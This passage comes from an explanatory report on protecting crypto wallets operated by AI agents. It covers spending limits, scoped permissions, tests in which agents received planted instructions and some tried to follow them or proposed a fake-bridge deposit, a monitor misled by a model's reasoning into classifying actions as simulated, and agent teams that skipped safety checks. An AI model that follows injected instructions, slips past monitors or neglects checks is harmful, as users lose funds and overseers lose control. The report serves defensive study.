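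| Human confirmation | Probably stops it | Unclear who would confirm | Minutes to hours |
| Delayed execution | Stops it if Pash notices in time | Unclear who would cancel | As long as the operator chooses |

A spending limit protects better against errors than against attackers. Lobstar Wilde made one huge payment by mistake, so refusing that payment would probably have prevented the loss. An attacker could have responded to a refusal by asking for smaller payments until the daily allowance ran out.

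A dollar limit also depends on the token's price. Lobstar Wilde's tokens were worth about $450,000 at the market price but sold for about $40,000. An attacker who could make a token look almost worthless could move a large amount of it without exceeding the limit. The operator could also limit the share of any token that may leave the wallet in a day.

Bankr already offered several such controls, including a read-only mode and lists of approved recipients, according to CryptoSlate. But Bankr's founder said nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet, so apparently no one could turn the controls on. Wallets that a service creates automatically would need strict limits by default.

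Attackers can exploit a permission long after someone grants it. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026) argues that a wallet should check everything a signature would allow others to do, and shows that a safe permission must limit the recipient, the total amount and the time. SushiSwap's users had set no limit on the amount, and attackers used Lien's old approvals almost six years after its rescue. The paper's software checks all three limits in microseconds.

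Tools for giving agents narrower permissions already exist. Shen and colleagues describe a Google payment system in which the user signs a mandate that limits the agent's spending. They also describe an Ethereum upgrade that lets an account's owner give an agent limited authority and later withdraw it, so the agent never needs the key to the whole account.

Simulation shows what a transaction would do, but somebody still has to check that this is what the user wanted. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) points out that an agent can reason correctly about a trade and still produce the wrong transaction, for instance by confusing units. Software could catch many such errors by comparing the simulated result with the amount in the request.

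### What tests of these safeguards found

*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller Claude Haiku model as agents that operated a wallet. Each model received six tasks containing planted instructions. In eight of the 12 attempts, the agent ignored the instruction or declined the task. In two others, Haiku tried to follow the instruction, but a safety filter blocked it.

In the remaining two, both models proposed a deposit into a fake bridge. The paper's own guard and a simple list of approved addresses both blocked it, but AI models acting as judges allowed a scripted version of the same deposit. A second AI model may fall for the same trick as the first, while a fixed list blocks any address that isn't on it, however convincing the request.

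The test was small, and the agents had been told, truthfully, that the blockchain was a testbed. The researchers thought this might have made the agents more careful than usual. Anthropic's findings suggest that it could also have made them less careful.

Anthropic also checked which of its existing monitors would have caught its incidents. One monitor, which reviews activity afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. But the same monitor would probably have missed the research model's incident if that model had not written about the harm it had done. An operator might therefore run the monitor both with and without the reasoning.

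Another safeguard, which checks each action before it happens, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the research model's. Anthropic expects that it would have stopped the first two incidents, partly because it asks a person after it blocks three actions in a row. The percentages cover all actions, including harmless ones, so they do not show how many harmful actions would have got through, and an agent with a wallet could cause an irreversible loss with just one.

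Anthropic and OpenAI both recommend several layers of protection. In its technical report on an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI adds that the controls must be independent of one another. Otherwise a control can fail in the same way as the agent it is checking, as the AI judges and the persuaded monitor did.

Many operators have not adopted even basic limits. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined 26 AI systems that trade options, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a set price. Seventeen could trade without requiring any human step, and 13 could lose an unlimited amount. An attacker who controls what such an agent reads can alter the price or date without changing its decision to buy or sell, so Wang and Saxena recommend limiting the possible loss from each order. These systems trade through ordinary brokers, but a wallet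 needs the same kind of limit.

### Teams of agents

An operator might hope that several agents would catch each other's mistakes. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They could not meet both goals, so they had to choose between patient safety and lower costs.

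Each team had a manager and eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two Opus models and at most about five for two other models. In a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. So a good result from a single agent, or from a team on a different task, is weak evidence of how well a team will do.

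The researchers attribute much of the gap between single agents and teams in the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software or to fix a problem outside their own part. These differences accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but a smaller share in the news task.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent the safety lead, with the power to change anyone's work, and have the manager write down the safety requirements. In the sepsis task, the share of cases that these teams caught was about 32 percentage points higher than for ordinary teams, and at least as high as for a single agent.

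The study used only Claude models, and none of its tasks involved payments or other irreversible actions. It still gives an operator reason to doubt that adding agents to check a payment will make it safer, unless one of them is clearly responsible for the check. Grok and Bankr's agent were not a team with a shared goal, but neither had the job of asking whether the payment made sense.

A safety lead with power over everything would also be the agent a thief most wanted to deceive. A wallet's operator could let the lead block payments but not make them. A thief who fooled the lead would then still have to fool the agent that pays.

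### Should a defender's agent act without waiting for a person?

Some defenders want AI to act at machine speed because people respond too late. K3 paused the sBOLD vault 43 minutes after a theft that took eight minutes. Unauthorized withdrawals at the exchange Binance continued for nearly four hours in October 2026, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026). Attackers may also become faster, and OpenAI warns that they may start using groups of autonomous agents.

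On this view, requiring human approval for every irreversible step is less cautious than it looks, because waiting during a theft also has an irreversible result. A defender whose staff need 40 minutes to approve a response has in effect accepted in advance the loss from any attack that takes eight minutes.

Opponents reply that an agent able to move money in an emergency can move it at any time. A thief who cannot break the contract can try to convince the agent that an emergency has begun. Romandini and colleagues warn that agents with access to private keys become targets themselves. Several defenders might also rely on the same model, so one successful deception could work against all of them.

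Even without an attacker, an agent that acts in seconds can make a permanent mistake before anyone notices. It might also start a rescue that shows copycats how to exploit a flaw, as trust__90 did at SushiSwap.

Both sides can cite the Binance hack. Faster automatic controls might have stopped the withdrawals sooner, but Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that the attackers had also used one of Binance's own AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that this was the only new element in the attack. The reports do not describe the tool as an autonomous defender, so the case is stronger evidence about giving AI tools access to sensitive systems than about letting them respond to thefts.

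The disagreement depends largely on what a wrong response would cost. Suppose one alarm in five is real, roughly the share of LookAhead's live warnings that researchers confirmed, and a prompt response to a real attack saves $1 million. Responding to every alarm is worthwhile if a needless response costs less than $250,000. A short pause would usually cost much less than that, but sending the whole balance to the wrong address could cost far more.

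The calculation changes if attackers can set off false alarms. If only one alarm in 100 were real, a needless response would have to cost less than about $10,000 for responding to be worthwhile. Some pauses would cost more than that, especially at lending services, where a pause can put borrowers' collateral at risk. An attacker might even trigger such a pause to profit from it.

The case for immediate action is therefore strong for short pauses and much weaker for transfers. But many contracts cannot be paused, and moving the money may be the only way to save it. An owner could then let the agent send money only to one recovery address chosen in advance, and enforce this limit with a rule outside the AI model. A thief who deceived the agent could cause disruption and perhaps expose a flaw, but could not make it send them the money. The owner would still have to protect the key to the recovery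 address, since anyone who stole it could trigger a false alarm and take everything the agent sent there.
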